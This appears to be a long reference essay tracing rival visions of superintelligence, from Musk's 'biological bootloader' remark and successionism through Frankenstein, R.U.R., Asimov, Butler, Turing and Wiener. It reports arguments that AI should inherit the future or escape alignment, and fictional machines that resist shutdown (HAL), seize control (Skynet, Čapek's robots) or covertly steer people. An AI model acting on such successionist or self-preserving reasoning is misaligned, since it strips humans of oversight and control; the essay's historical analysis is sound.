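# Superintelligence as humanity's successor or as its servant: a history of the rival visions

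## Three views of what machines smarter than people would mean for humanity

Superintelligence is machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Novelists, scientists and engineers have argued for about two centuries, mostly without using that word, over what would become of people once such minds existed. Some expected machines to replace humanity, others expected people to join with them, and others held that people should stay in charge and machines should serve them. The argument has since moved from books into the companies trying to build the machines.

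In October 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, posted that spreading superintelligence through space would count as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (quoted in Mother Jones, *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life*, 2026). The biological bootloader is humanity. A bootloader is the small program that runs first when a computer starts. It loads the operating system, hands over control and has nothing more to do. Five months earlier Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had written that the company wanted tools "to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them" (quoted in The Nation, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*).

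The two remarks are not quite opposites. Altman was talking about jobs, and he went on to call "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. *AI's big messaging pivot*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, also treats his post as a statement about employment. Musk named a success but did not say what would happen to people afterward. Mother Jones took him to mean an AI that tramples everyone on its way to the stars. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by the philosopher Émile Torres in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The metaphor suggests that reading, but Musk did not state it, and in December he told an interviewer that he wanted both humanity and AI to thrive, as Gândul reported in *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri,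 roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026).

### What the word covers

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, his paper from the late 1990s, defines it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every field, and he counts wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creativity in science. A program that only plays chess or proves theorems therefore doesn't qualify, however well it does so. Under this definition, a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom also left open whether it would have experiences, a question that becomes important below.

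Since September 2026 the word has had a second, much looser use in the United States. President Trump signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order uses an existing statute's definition of artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set, which would seem to include a program that suggests films. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Musk adopted the new name within days and promised to rename a company to match, Pearl reported in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders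 to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The older dispute is still about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### Displacement, merger and human control

On the displacement view, machines will take humanity's place, either by ending it or by taking over its role and power. The usual argument for this view draws on a comparison between people and other animals. Bostrom likes to compare people, who dominate the planet, with gorillas, a fellow primate close to annihilation, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Musk uses chimpanzees instead, and told *The Economist* in July 2026 that it was hard to imagine the chimpanzee in charge, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026). The comparison shows that a large gap in intelligence has gone together with a large gap in power in one case, but it is weaker evidence about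 machines, because gorillas did not design people or choose their goals. Whether designers can use that advantage over machines is the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

Some people hope that AI will displace humanity. Their position, called successionism, is that AI should inherit the future even if humans do not survive. Mother Jones describes it as the belief that humans are a stepping-stone in cosmic evolution towards a worthy successor. The moral argument for it is that AIs might become better than people as well as cleverer, in which case it would be wrong to hold them down, or even to align them with human values.

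The merger view is that people will join with machines and continue in altered form. Altman made a short case for it in *The Merge* (2017). He claimed that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first, and that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concluded that the best outcome is for people and machines to become a single team. The alternative he named was for people to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. Nine years later, Musk called the bootloader role a success.

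The argument depends most on its second step, which is also the least secure. Altman asserted, without arguing for it, that an AI would want dominance as an animal species might. Merging might also move the conflict rather than end it. The Nation asks who would own the computers that ran digital minds, and whether anyone but the rich could join. "Merge" can mean very different things. Altman thought that the process had already begun, because people take direction from their phones, and he counted close friendship with a chatbot as one possible form. Yet in 2016 he had described the extreme version as mind uploading, or copying the working pattern of a brain into a computer, where the person would supposedly live on. People's dependence on their phones does not show that anyone could survive as software. Altman also remarked that people had stopped saying "singularity", the point after which,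 on some accounts, machine-driven change outruns human understanding or control. He suspected that they dropped the word partly because it suggests a single moment, whereas he expected a gradual change.

On the human-centred view, even very capable machines should serve people, who remain in charge. Altman was writing in these terms by 2026, when he and OpenAI's chief scientist signed *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of the company's plans (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They called for systems that stay subject to human control, and wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous and that deciding what is worth doing would be a key long-term role for people. The same document lists an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, with AI systems perhaps doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki see no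 contradiction, since they want that researcher to remain steerable and think alignment work needs its help. But people would then be setting the direction of work that machines increasingly carry out, including work on the next machines, and it is fair to doubt whether they would still be in charge.

### What happens to people, and whether the writer minds

The human-centred view is about what *should* happen, so someone can hold it and still expect a different outcome. It therefore helps to separate two parts of each author's position that readers often confuse: what the author thinks will happen to people, and whether the author welcomes that outcome, fears it or only forecasts it.

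People might die out, live on without power, turn into something else, or keep control. In the *Economist* interview, Musk put the chance that AI contributes to human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, but he expected people to lose meaningful control within about ten years, so in most of the future he described, humans survive but do not rule. Some people would choose such a future. Torres describes a scenario called "AI 2040", co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs that then run a utopia on their behalf. Torres is hostile to the scenario, but if the description is right, it is hard to classify. The machines serve people, as the human-centred view demands, yet it is still a benign form of displacement because people are no longer in charge.

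People who predict the same outcome can also feel very differently about it. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would come to stand above people as people stand above horses and dogs, and he called for a war to the death against them, though it is unclear how seriously he meant it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), also expected machines to take over the leading role, but he looked forward to it as a parent looks forward to a child's success. Musk's attitude changed while he kept using the same metaphor. In 2014 he hoped that people were *not* just the boot loader (Arena Magazine, *The Silicon Man*), but added that this looked increasingly probable (Alvy, *Superinteligencias futuras*, 2015). In early 2026 he was stating it as fact (The News International, *Elon Musk*, 2026), and by October he was describing it as a success.

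### Intelligence, consciousness and hostility

The old fear of created minds tends to follow one plot, in which a machine becomes intelligent, then becomes conscious, and then hates its makers or rebels against them. Intelligence, consciousness and hostility need not go together.

Intelligence here means the ability to find means to ends across many kinds of problem. Consciousness is having experiences at all, and hostility is wanting to harm someone. A dog can suffer without being able to do algebra, and few people suppose that a chess program enjoys winning, even though it beats every grandmaster. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns only what an intellect can do, so it leaves open whether that intellect feels anything. It may still turn out that any mind that general must have experiences, but people would have to discover that about minds because it doesn't follow from the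 meaning of the word.

People pushed gorillas towards extinction mostly because they wanted the forest, not because they hated them. A machine with greater abilities than people and its own use for the same resources could do as much to them without malice, and nothing in the comparison requires it to feel anything. The comparison does not prove that a machine would do this, but it does show that "machines will never be conscious" and "machines will never hate us" are weak grounds for feeling safe, even if both are true.

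Consciousness matters more to the question of whether a mechanical successor would be worth having. If machines that feel nothing filled the galaxy, many people would call it empty, however clever the machines were. If the machines did feel, their interests might count for something in their own right. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Musk did not seem very concerned about human survival and would be content so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz is a severe critic of Musk, but his interpretation correctly describes the reasoning of hopeful successionists, who think the machine consciousness that frightens readers of the old stories would make the handover worthwhile.

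### Torres on replacement

Torres thinks that talk of successionism has drawn attention away from a larger group. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres distinguishes machines that replace us from posthumans that grow out of us. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or human work but is no longer human in body or abilities. In Torres's account, successionists want AIs built from scratch that displace people like an invasive species. Others want to become the new beings themselves, through radical enhancement or uploading. Many of them are transhumanists, who want to use technology to raise human abilities and lifespan beyond their natural limits, and they may strongly object to the successionist plan because it leaves them out.

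The distinction between machines that replace us and machines that grow out of us is useful but less sharp than it looks, because it depends on what counts as descent. Moravec's robots would not descend biologically from humans, but he called them children because human minds would have made them and they would carry human culture forward.

Torres also distinguishes coexistence from replacement. Someone with the coexistence view accepts creating or becoming a posthuman species but rejects replacing humanity with it. Torres considers coexistence hopeless. If posthumans ran the world, ordinary people would contribute nothing and would use up resources that posthumans could spend on other things, so posthumans would have no reason to keep them. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* applies similar reasoning to Altman and argues that his good outcome, the merge, would end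 the human species as surely as his bad one.

This is a serious worry, and the example of the gorillas supports it. But it assumes that the powerful keep only what is useful to them, whereas people often spend money to preserve animals and old buildings that earn them nothing. A defender of coexistence would say that the whole purpose of alignment is to make such restraint dependable. Nobody has shown that this can be done, though Torres has not shown that it is impossible. Torres also moves from predicting an outcome to claiming that others want it. Torres lists Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, among the "pro-extinctionists", while granting that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. The label rests on what Torres thinks would follow from Amodei's hopes, but someone can be badly wrong about where a plan leads without wanting that outcome.

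### The cases by date

- 1818 to the 1940s: *Frankenstein*, the play *R.U.R.* and the robot stories of Isaac Asimov, who named the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the Frankenstein complex.
- 1863 to 1965: Butler on machines as the next stage of evolution, and the statistician I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion, a supposed runaway in which machines design ever better machines.
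- 1960 and 1962: J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart on computers that extend human thought.
- 1988: Moravec's *Mind Children*, with robots as humanity's heirs.
- 1999 and 2005: Ray Kurzweil's books on the merger of people and machines.
- 2000: Bill Joy's alarm at these prospects, and Jaron Lanier's charge that the enthusiasts had founded a religion.
- 2019: Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, on danger without consciousness or hostility.
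- The 2020s: the successionists, who would hand the future to AI.
- 2025 and 2026: "humanist superintelligence" and Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, two cases for keeping humans in charge.
- The 2020s: research on what stories of hostile machines do to public opinion and to AI models.

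## Frankenstein, R.U.R. and Asimov: the created being that turns on its maker

People who fear that a thinking machine will hate its makers still use the title of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as shorthand. The created being in her novel does kill, but only after about eighteen months of consciousness, and Shelley describes at length how people mistreat him during that time. A century later, in *R.U.R.*, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek gave artificial workers a different reason to revolt. Isaac Asimov was tired of the plot by the 1940s and wrote stories in which robots go wrong without hating anyone.

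### How Shelley's creature comes to kill

In Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt in Germany, discovers how to give life to dead matter. He then makes two choices that later harm him. He considers starting with a simpler being than a man, but success has made him too confident to do so. He also abandons his first plan and makes the creature about eight feet tall, because small parts slow him down. When the creature opens his eyes, Victor finds him hideous and runs from the room. The creature follows him to his bed, stretches out a hand and tries to speak, and Victor runs again. The next day he finds the creature gone and claps his hands for joy.

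The creature later tells his own story, on a glacier in the Alps. At first he saw, felt, heard and smelt all at once and could not tell one sense from another. Over some weeks he learned to separate them, and then to tell an insect from a plant and a sparrow's note from a blackbird's. He burned his hand in a fire, and later noticed that wet wood dries near the heat and then burns. The way he learns resembles John Locke's account of the mind, which begins empty and builds its ideas from sensation.

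The creature took longer to learn language. He hid in a hovel built against the cottage of the De Laceys, a family of French exiles, and watched them through a chink in the wall. He saw that their speech could make a listener smile or cry, and after some months he had learned a few words, the first of which included *fire*, *milk*, *bread* and *wood*. Then Safie, the Arabian woman whom the son Felix loved, arrived speaking no French. The creature followed her lessons from his hiding place and learned faster than she did. He went on to read Plutarch, Goethe's *Werther* and *Paradise Lost*, which he took for a true history. He compared himself first with Adam and then with Satan, though Satan, unlike him, had companions. In the pocket of a coat he had taken from the laboratory, he also found Victor's journal, which described his body with disgust.

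The creature treated the family well. He stopped stealing their food when he saw that they were hungry, and at night he cut firewood and left it at their door. He knew that his looks frightened people, since villagers had driven him off with stones, so he waited until the blind father was alone before visiting. The old man was kind to him. Then the others came home, and the old man's son Felix beat him with a stick. The creature could have torn Felix apart but did not. After the family fled, he burned their empty cottage. In the spring he pulled a drowning girl out of a river, and a man who came looking for her shot him.

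The creature kills only after this. Near Geneva he seizes a small boy, hoping to bring him up as a friend and thinking a child is too young to have learned a horror of deformity. The boy screams, calls him a monster and says that his father is M. Frankenstein. The boy is Victor's brother William, and the creature strangles him.

"I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," the creature tells Victor. He is about to ask for something, so he has a motive for saying this, and readers have only his word for most of it. Victor recounts the speech to Walton, an Arctic explorer who records it in his letters, and warns him about the creature's eloquence. Misery also doesn't explain everything the creature does. After killing William, he plants the boy's locket on a servant, Justine, who hangs for the murder. He later admits over Victor's corpse that he willingly chose evil. Still, Victor accepts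 that the creature showed promise of virtue when his life began, and that other people's loathing ruined it. Shelley never suggests that becoming conscious made him hate people.

### The unfinished mate

The creature asks Victor for a female of his own kind. He promises that they will go to the wilds of South America, live on acorns and berries, and never trouble anyone. Victor agrees, partly because he thinks he owes it to the creature and partly because he is afraid. He takes his instruments to one of the remotest Orkney islands and has built much of the second body before he begins to think about what he is doing.

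Victor knows nothing of the female's character, which might be far worse than her mate's. The creature has sworn to leave human society, but she might refuse to honour a bargain made before she existed. The pair might hate each other. Even if they don't, they will want children, and "a race of devils" will spread over the earth and may endanger the existence of the human species. Victor asks whether he has any right to take that risk for his own peace, and tears her unfinished body to pieces. In revenge the creature murders Victor's friend Clerval and then his bride, Elizabeth.

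This is an early version of the fear that humanity will be displaced, though the rival is flesh and not a machine. While building the first creature, Victor had looked forward to a new species that would bless him as its creator, and he now fears the same prospect.

Victor's argument is weaker than it sounds, because he barely separates two dangers. The first is malice. He has to suppose that the creature's children would inherit it, but the creature became malicious because of the way people treated him. Children whose parents loved them, far from any village, might have no malice. The second danger is that a race like the creature could crowd people out even if it were as gentle as the De Laceys, because he is stronger and faster than a man, eats coarser food and bears heat and cold better. It also doesn't occur to Victor to build a female who cannot bear children, which would have met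 his largest objection. His point about the bargain is better, since one created being's promise does not bind the next, however sincere the creature is.

### Making the creature or abandoning him

Many people take *Frankenstein* as a warning that some things should not be made. Victor draws that moral himself when he tells Walton to learn from his example how dangerous knowledge is. Opponents of genetically modified crops drew on the same warning when they coined the word "frankenfoods".

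In his essay *Love Your Monsters*, the French philosopher and anthropologist Bruno Latour argued that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, not inventing him through ambition and high technology. Latour (2015) later told an audience that this abandonment had made the creature wicked. *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, from the essay's publisher, the Breakthrough Institute, drew the general lesson that people should raise their technologies as they would raise children. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters* applies the argument to Elon Musk, who feared that AI developers were "summoning the devil" and was working on settling other planets. On Latour's reading, someone who plans to escape to Mars is repeating Victor's flight from the laboratory.

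Much in the novel supports Latour. The creature behaves well before he commits any crimes, and each step towards them follows a rejection. On the glacier Victor feels, for the first time, that a creator has duties towards his creature. He also wavers in his warning about knowledge. On his deathbed he tells Walton to avoid ambition, then asks himself why he is saying this, since "another may succeed". Shelley's husband Percy, who wrote the 1818 preface in her voice, gave a further reason not to take Victor's opinions for hers when he told readers that the hero's views were not always the author's.

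But other people reject the creature too. A shepherd runs from him, villagers stone him, Felix beats him and a stranger shoots him. In his last speech, the creature complains that all humankind sinned against him. If Victor had stayed, he could have prepared people for the creature's appearance, which might have made a great difference. The creature thinks he should have won over the De Laceys gradually. But even a well-loved creature would have been eight feet tall and wanted a mate.

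Near death, Victor defends himself by saying that he had a duty to make the creature as happy as he could, but a greater duty to his fellow human beings, because more happiness and misery were at stake among them. He judges his past conduct blameless, which is too generous and ignores the night he ran away from the creature. But the two duties do conflict, and even a devoted parent of a dangerous new species would face that conflict, so telling makers to love what they make does not resolve it.

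The Australian writer Clive Hamilton raised a different objection in *Love Your Scapegoats*. He argued that Shelley's plot would need rewriting before it could serve as Latour's parable, and he rewrote it. In his version Victor is only a nervous assistant, and his chemistry teacher, Waldman, brings the creature to life, stays with him and glories in him. This Waldman passes Latour's test of not abandoning his creation, but nobody would feel safer, because a maker can be so proud of his work that he stops asking what it might do. Shelley's novel best fits a view between the two readings, that making a mind creates duties both to that mind and to everyone who will have to live with it. Victor considered neither duty until he had finished.

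### Čapek's robots

Victor works alone and in secret, but in *R.U.R.*, Čapek (1921) has a company manufacture and sell the created beings. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, and the play brought the word "robot" into English. Karel Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef, who took it from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour.

Čapek's robots are made of an artificial living substance rather than metal. The factory mixes it in vats and turns it into organs, nerves and skin, so the robots look like people. Old Rossum, who discovered the substance, wanted to prove that God was unnecessary by making real human beings. A younger Rossum, an engineer, wanted workers and left out everything that did not help with work. The general manager, Harry Domin, explains this to Helena Glory, a visitor who has come to stand up for the robots' rights. He tells her that a working machine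 "must not play the piano" and must not feel happy, any more than a petrol engine should have tassels. His ideal is a world in which robots make goods so cheap that nobody has to work.

The design already has two flaws. A robot sometimes throws down whatever it is holding and grinds its teeth. The managers treat this as a defect and have the robot scrapped, while Helena suspects that it is a soul. Robots also damage themselves because they feel no pain, so Dr Gall, head of the physiology department, is working on a way to make them feel it and cut the company's losses.

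Ten years later Helena has married Domin. Robots have taken the workers' jobs, governments have armed robots and sent them to war, and women have stopped having children. At Helena's request, Gall has made a few hundred robots more like people by changing what he calls their irritability, roughly their readiness to feel and react. Helena was afraid of the robots and had asked him to give them souls, thinking that robots who resembled people would understand people and hate them less. Domin answers that nobody hates human beings as much as other human beings do. Radius, a robot with an unusually large brain, announces that he wants no master and would like to be a master himself. The robots form a union, declare humanity their enemy and call on robots everywhere to kill every human being. They spare only Alquist, the company's builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

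Gall blames himself for the revolt, and the plot seems to support him, since the robots rebelled after he made them more human. But Busman, the company's commercial director, calculates during the siege that a few hundred altered robots are too few to matter among so many millions. He blames the total number of robots, which nobody in the room chose, because the company made as many as the world wanted to buy. Čapek lets both explanations stand, and they are compatible. Gall's robots supplied the will to revolt, but they could win only because people had already handed over their work and their weapons. Without Gall's changes the robots might never have rebelled, but people would still have depended on them for everything.

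After their victory, the robots face extinction because they cannot reproduce and they wear out after about twenty years. Helena had burned the only instructions for making more, hoping that human births would start again. Alquist, now the last human being, tries to rediscover the method and fails. Then he notices two robots made by Gall, Primus and a female robot also called Helena, laughing together. He tests them by threatening to dissect one of them, and each offers to die in the other's place. He sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

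The synopsis printed in the New York edition of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* presents the ending as mankind starting afresh and nature winning after all. But only one old man, Alquist, is left of mankind, and the species that starts afresh is a different one with human feelings. Victor Frankenstein tore apart the female creature he was making to prevent a "race of devils". In Čapek's last scene such a race begins, and Alquist blesses it because the robot couple can love. The robots had always been strong and capable, but that had not made him want them to inherit the earth. Gall's alterations, which helped to cause the massacre, also produced the two beings who make the future bearable to him. Several later writers who hoped for mechanical successors reasoned much as Alquist does, though few of them depicted a massacre first.

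The play is weak evidence about what machines will do, and Čapek did not offer it as a forecast. When George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others debated it publicly in London, he replied that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The most important actions in the play are those of the people, who build a class of workers to have no needs, add pain when doing so is profitable, and arm them against one another.

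### Asimov's rules

By the time Asimov began writing, around 1940, robots that destroyed their makers had become a cliché of the science fiction magazines. He called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex and thought it an odd attitude to a manufactured object. People put hilts on knives and insulation on wires, and he supposed that they would put safeguards into robots too. He responded to the fear directly in *Robbie*, the opening story of *I, Robot*. As EBSCO summarises it, people distrust the family's robot until he saves their daughter's life by instant, unthinking action. Yet Asimov allowed the fear some basis in *Little Lost Robot* (1947), where a mathematician teases a colleague about her Frankenstein complex but concedes that it has some justification, and she turns out to be right about the robot.

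The safeguards are the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, set out in full for the first time:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

In *Runaround*, each of Asimov's Three Laws sets up what he calls a potential in the robot's brain, a push whose strength varies with the circumstances. So although the laws look like a strict ranking, a higher law does not always override a lower one. The plot depends on this.

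Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are reopening a mining station on Mercury. The equipment that shields them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends a robot named Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy is still circling the pool, and when they find him he staggers like a drunk and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

Powell works out why Speedy is circling the pool. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so the manufacturer strengthened his Third Law. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pushes him toward the pool with only a weak, steady force. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron, so the Third Law pushes him back harder as he gets closer. He advances until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats until the order is stronger again. The points where the two forces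 balance form a rough circle around the pool, and he follows it.

The engineers try to break the balance by throwing down oxalic acid, which releases more carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy backs away until he reaches a new balance, then moves in again as the gas disperses. Powell sees that changing the strength of the Second or Third Law only moves the circle. He needs the First Law, so he walks out into sunlight that would kill him and calls for help. Speedy recovers and carries him to the shade. Given a new order to get selenium from another pool no matter what, he returns in about 42 minutes.

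It was sensible for the designers to protect an expensive machine and for Donovan to give a routine order in an ordinary voice, but the two decisions combined badly in a place the designers had not foreseen. The men also took for granted that their lives depended on the selenium, and Donovan did not mention this in his order. Had Speedy known, the First Law would presumably have made him go straight in.

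Vanderbilt University Libraries' *Runaround* praises the story for treating robots as helpful companions instead of threats, but these robots don't always obey. When Powell is staggering in the sun, an older robot comes to save him. He orders it to stay away because he needs Speedy to rescue him, but it keeps coming because no order can outweigh the First Law. Asimov took this idea to its conclusion in *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), where machines that run the world's economy start secretly steering people for their own good. People lose control of their future because the machines follow the First Law.

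The older robots call every human "Master" and will not normally move unless someone is riding on their shoulders. Powell says that the makers built "slave complexes" into them when Earth was threatening to ban robots, and Donovan remarks that it did not help. Asimov plays this for comedy, but the robots in *R.U.R.* were also designed as slaves, and Čapek thought this was the problem. If Asimov's robots can feel, the Three Laws keep people safe by making another kind of mind unable to refuse them.

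### The part consciousness plays

Shelley's creature turns on people because they drive him away, and Čapek's robots do so because people use them as tools after giving them feelings. Asimov's robot Speedy nearly kills two men because his rules conflict, but he never turns on them, and he apologises repeatedly afterwards.

Consciousness therefore matters less in each successive work. The plot of *Frankenstein* depends on it, since a creature that felt nothing could not suffer from loneliness or want revenge. Its role in *R.U.R.* is less clear, because the revolt needs Radius and his resentment, but Busman's point about numbers would hold even for robots without feelings. In *Runaround* it hardly matters. Speedy sounds embarrassed, and perhaps he is, but a machine without consciousness would walk the same circle if the same two forces acted on it. Asimov had set out to counter the fear of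 malicious robots, but he also described a danger that needs neither malice nor consciousness, decades before the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued at length that it was real.

The two most famous later versions of the pattern mix these causes. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL runs a spaceship, learns that the astronauts mean to disconnect it, and kills all but one of the crew. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains that HAL exists to give accurate information but has been instructed to hide the purpose of the voyage from the men on board, and the strain leads it to make errors. This resembles Speedy's conflict, except that HAL also fears disconnection because it believes it would cease to exist. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet, a defence network with control of the weapons,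 became intelligent, judged all people to be a threat and set out to exterminate them. He mentions no mistreatment or conflicting orders. The 1991 sequel added that Skynet became self-aware and that people panicked and tried to switch it off.

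## From Butler to Good: machines as the next stage of evolution

In 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler applied its theory to machinery. Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", which described how machines might displace humanity. Unlike Frankenstein's creature and Čapek's robots, which turn on people who have wronged them, Butler's machines take over because people find them useful, and they treat people kindly afterwards. Over the next hundred years, several mathematicians turned this half-joking idea into a serious argument about computers.

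### Darwin applied to machinery

Butler begins by treating the lever as the common ancestor of all machines. Comparing it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of his day, he finds that machines have developed much faster than plants or animals. He leaves it to better-educated people to sort machines into genera and species, trace the links between them, and list their rudimentary organs, which are parts that no longer have a function but show what a machine descends from. His own example of descent is the watch, which came from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He suggests that clocks may die out, as the early saurians did, if everyone comes to carry a watch.

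In Darwin's theory, natural selection determines which variants of an animal survive. Butler writes that "subservience to the use of man" plays this role among machines. People copy the machines that serve them well and stop making the others.

Butler argues that people come to depend on the machines they select. Selecting them ought to keep people in charge, as it has through centuries of breeding dogs for usefulness, but the more useful machines become, the more people spend their lives tending them. Meanwhile, inventors keep adding what he calls self-regulating, self-acting power, such as a device that holds an unattended engine at a steady speed. He expects this power to become for machines what intellect has been for people, and concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

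He then predicts that the ruling machines will feel no jealousy, greed or guilt, and that people will look up to them as models of self-control. People will be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably be better off than in their present wild state. Butler thinks the machines will be kind because they will need people to feed and repair them and to build their young. But this reason holds only as long as the machines cannot reproduce without help. Butler admits that they may one day reproduce on their own, since people would like nothing better than to see "a fertile union between two steam engines".

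Butler then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he takes the objection as proof that people are already slaves. The letter is partly a joke, since it also claims that eating meat has made farm animals happier. But the last step fails as an argument, because people could not give up wheat either, and few would say that wheat rules them. A machine would have to make decisions to rule people, and the machines of 1863 made almost none.

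### Two authors in *Erewhon*

Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator reaches a country that has outlawed machinery. Because he is carrying a watch, he may have to stand trial for bringing machines back, according to Sci Phi Journal. To understand the ban, he reads an old Erewhonian text called "The Book of the Machines".

"The Book of the Machines," in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, begins by suggesting that people may be wrong to deny that machines could become conscious. Someone who saw the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have made the same mistake by insisting that nothing conscious could ever come from it. The comparison shows that confident denials can be wrong, but it doesn't make conscious machines likely, because the same argument could be made about a planet that never produced life.

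The fictional author in Butler's chapters argues that machines can reproduce without mating like animals. He describes a complicated machine as "a city or society" whose parts come from different specialised machines. A steam engine can therefore have many parents, each of which makes one kind of part. He grants that the parallel with living things is incomplete and probably always will be, but he thinks it is close enough to make people uneasy. He also thinks people have a duty to check the evil of the machines' advance before it is too late.

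He is also less trusting than Cellarius, who promised that the machines would be kind masters. This author doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on any machine's moral sense. He also wonders whether man might end as a parasite on the machines, in Butler's words "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

The narrator then reports an opponent, who holds that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a man grows an organ called an umbrella when it rains, and his memory goes into his pocket-book. Such organs matter more to him than his whiskers. If this is right, machines can no more displace people than an arm can displace its owner, and a better machine makes a more capable person. Yet the opponent also fears that if machines remove the pressures people live under, the human body may shrink to a useless remnant and leave a person who is "nothing but soul and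 mechanism".

These chapters already contain most of the later dispute. The alarmed author states the displacement view as a warning. His opponent supplies the idea behind both the merger view and the hope that computers will extend human thought while people stay in charge. The two men agree that people and machines are growing together, but disagree about which is becoming part of the other. The limb theory fits an umbrella well, because an umbrella does nothing until somebody opens it, but it fits a machine less well the more the machine does without its owner.

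The Erewhonians side with the alarmed author. Butler seems to have taken the limb theory further. In a later preface he explained that he had first tried it in a second article for *The Press*, and that it led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877). He gave part of that theory to an Erewhonian philosopher and described that part as "quite sound".

### Turing on the radio

Butler had expected the change to take ages, but Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the basic principles of the computer, thought it might be quick. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places this line at the start of the modern argument about machine takeover.

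The scholarly article *Irony with a Point* quotes Turing's two reasons why people should expect machines to take control "at some stage", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

Butler's machines improved only when people improved them, which was the weakest part of his 1863 letter. Turing fixes this because his machines can learn, so they no longer need people to improve them. But he does not explain how machines that think better than people would come to control them, and very clever people often have little power over others. His tone is also hard to judge. *Irony with a Point* notes that he was talking about intellectuals who feared that machines would take their jobs, and he may have enjoyed alarming them.

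### Wiener and the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a clearer account of how people might lose control. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they thought a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it. That belief was excusable in Butler's time, when machines supplied only power, but newer machines did some thinking.

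Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple program gives fixed weights to features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then chooses the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and calculates which weights would have been most closely associated with winning. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, the program could beat its programmer. It still played the endgame clumsily because it used the same strategy when the board was nearly empty, but its programmer could no longer foresee what it would do.

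He therefore worried about speed. People may eventually be able to understand any machine, but understanding it after it has finished is no use. He compared the designers to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Similarly, someone can have a switch that stops a machine and still not know in time that it needs stopping.

Wiener also worried about the purposes people give machines. In one of his examples, a manager sets a bottle factory to produce as much as possible, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy. In another, a government uses war games to train a machine to fight a nuclear war, since it can't practice in real ones. If the scoring rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that people had better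 be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Stuart Russell later based much of his own case on that sentence.

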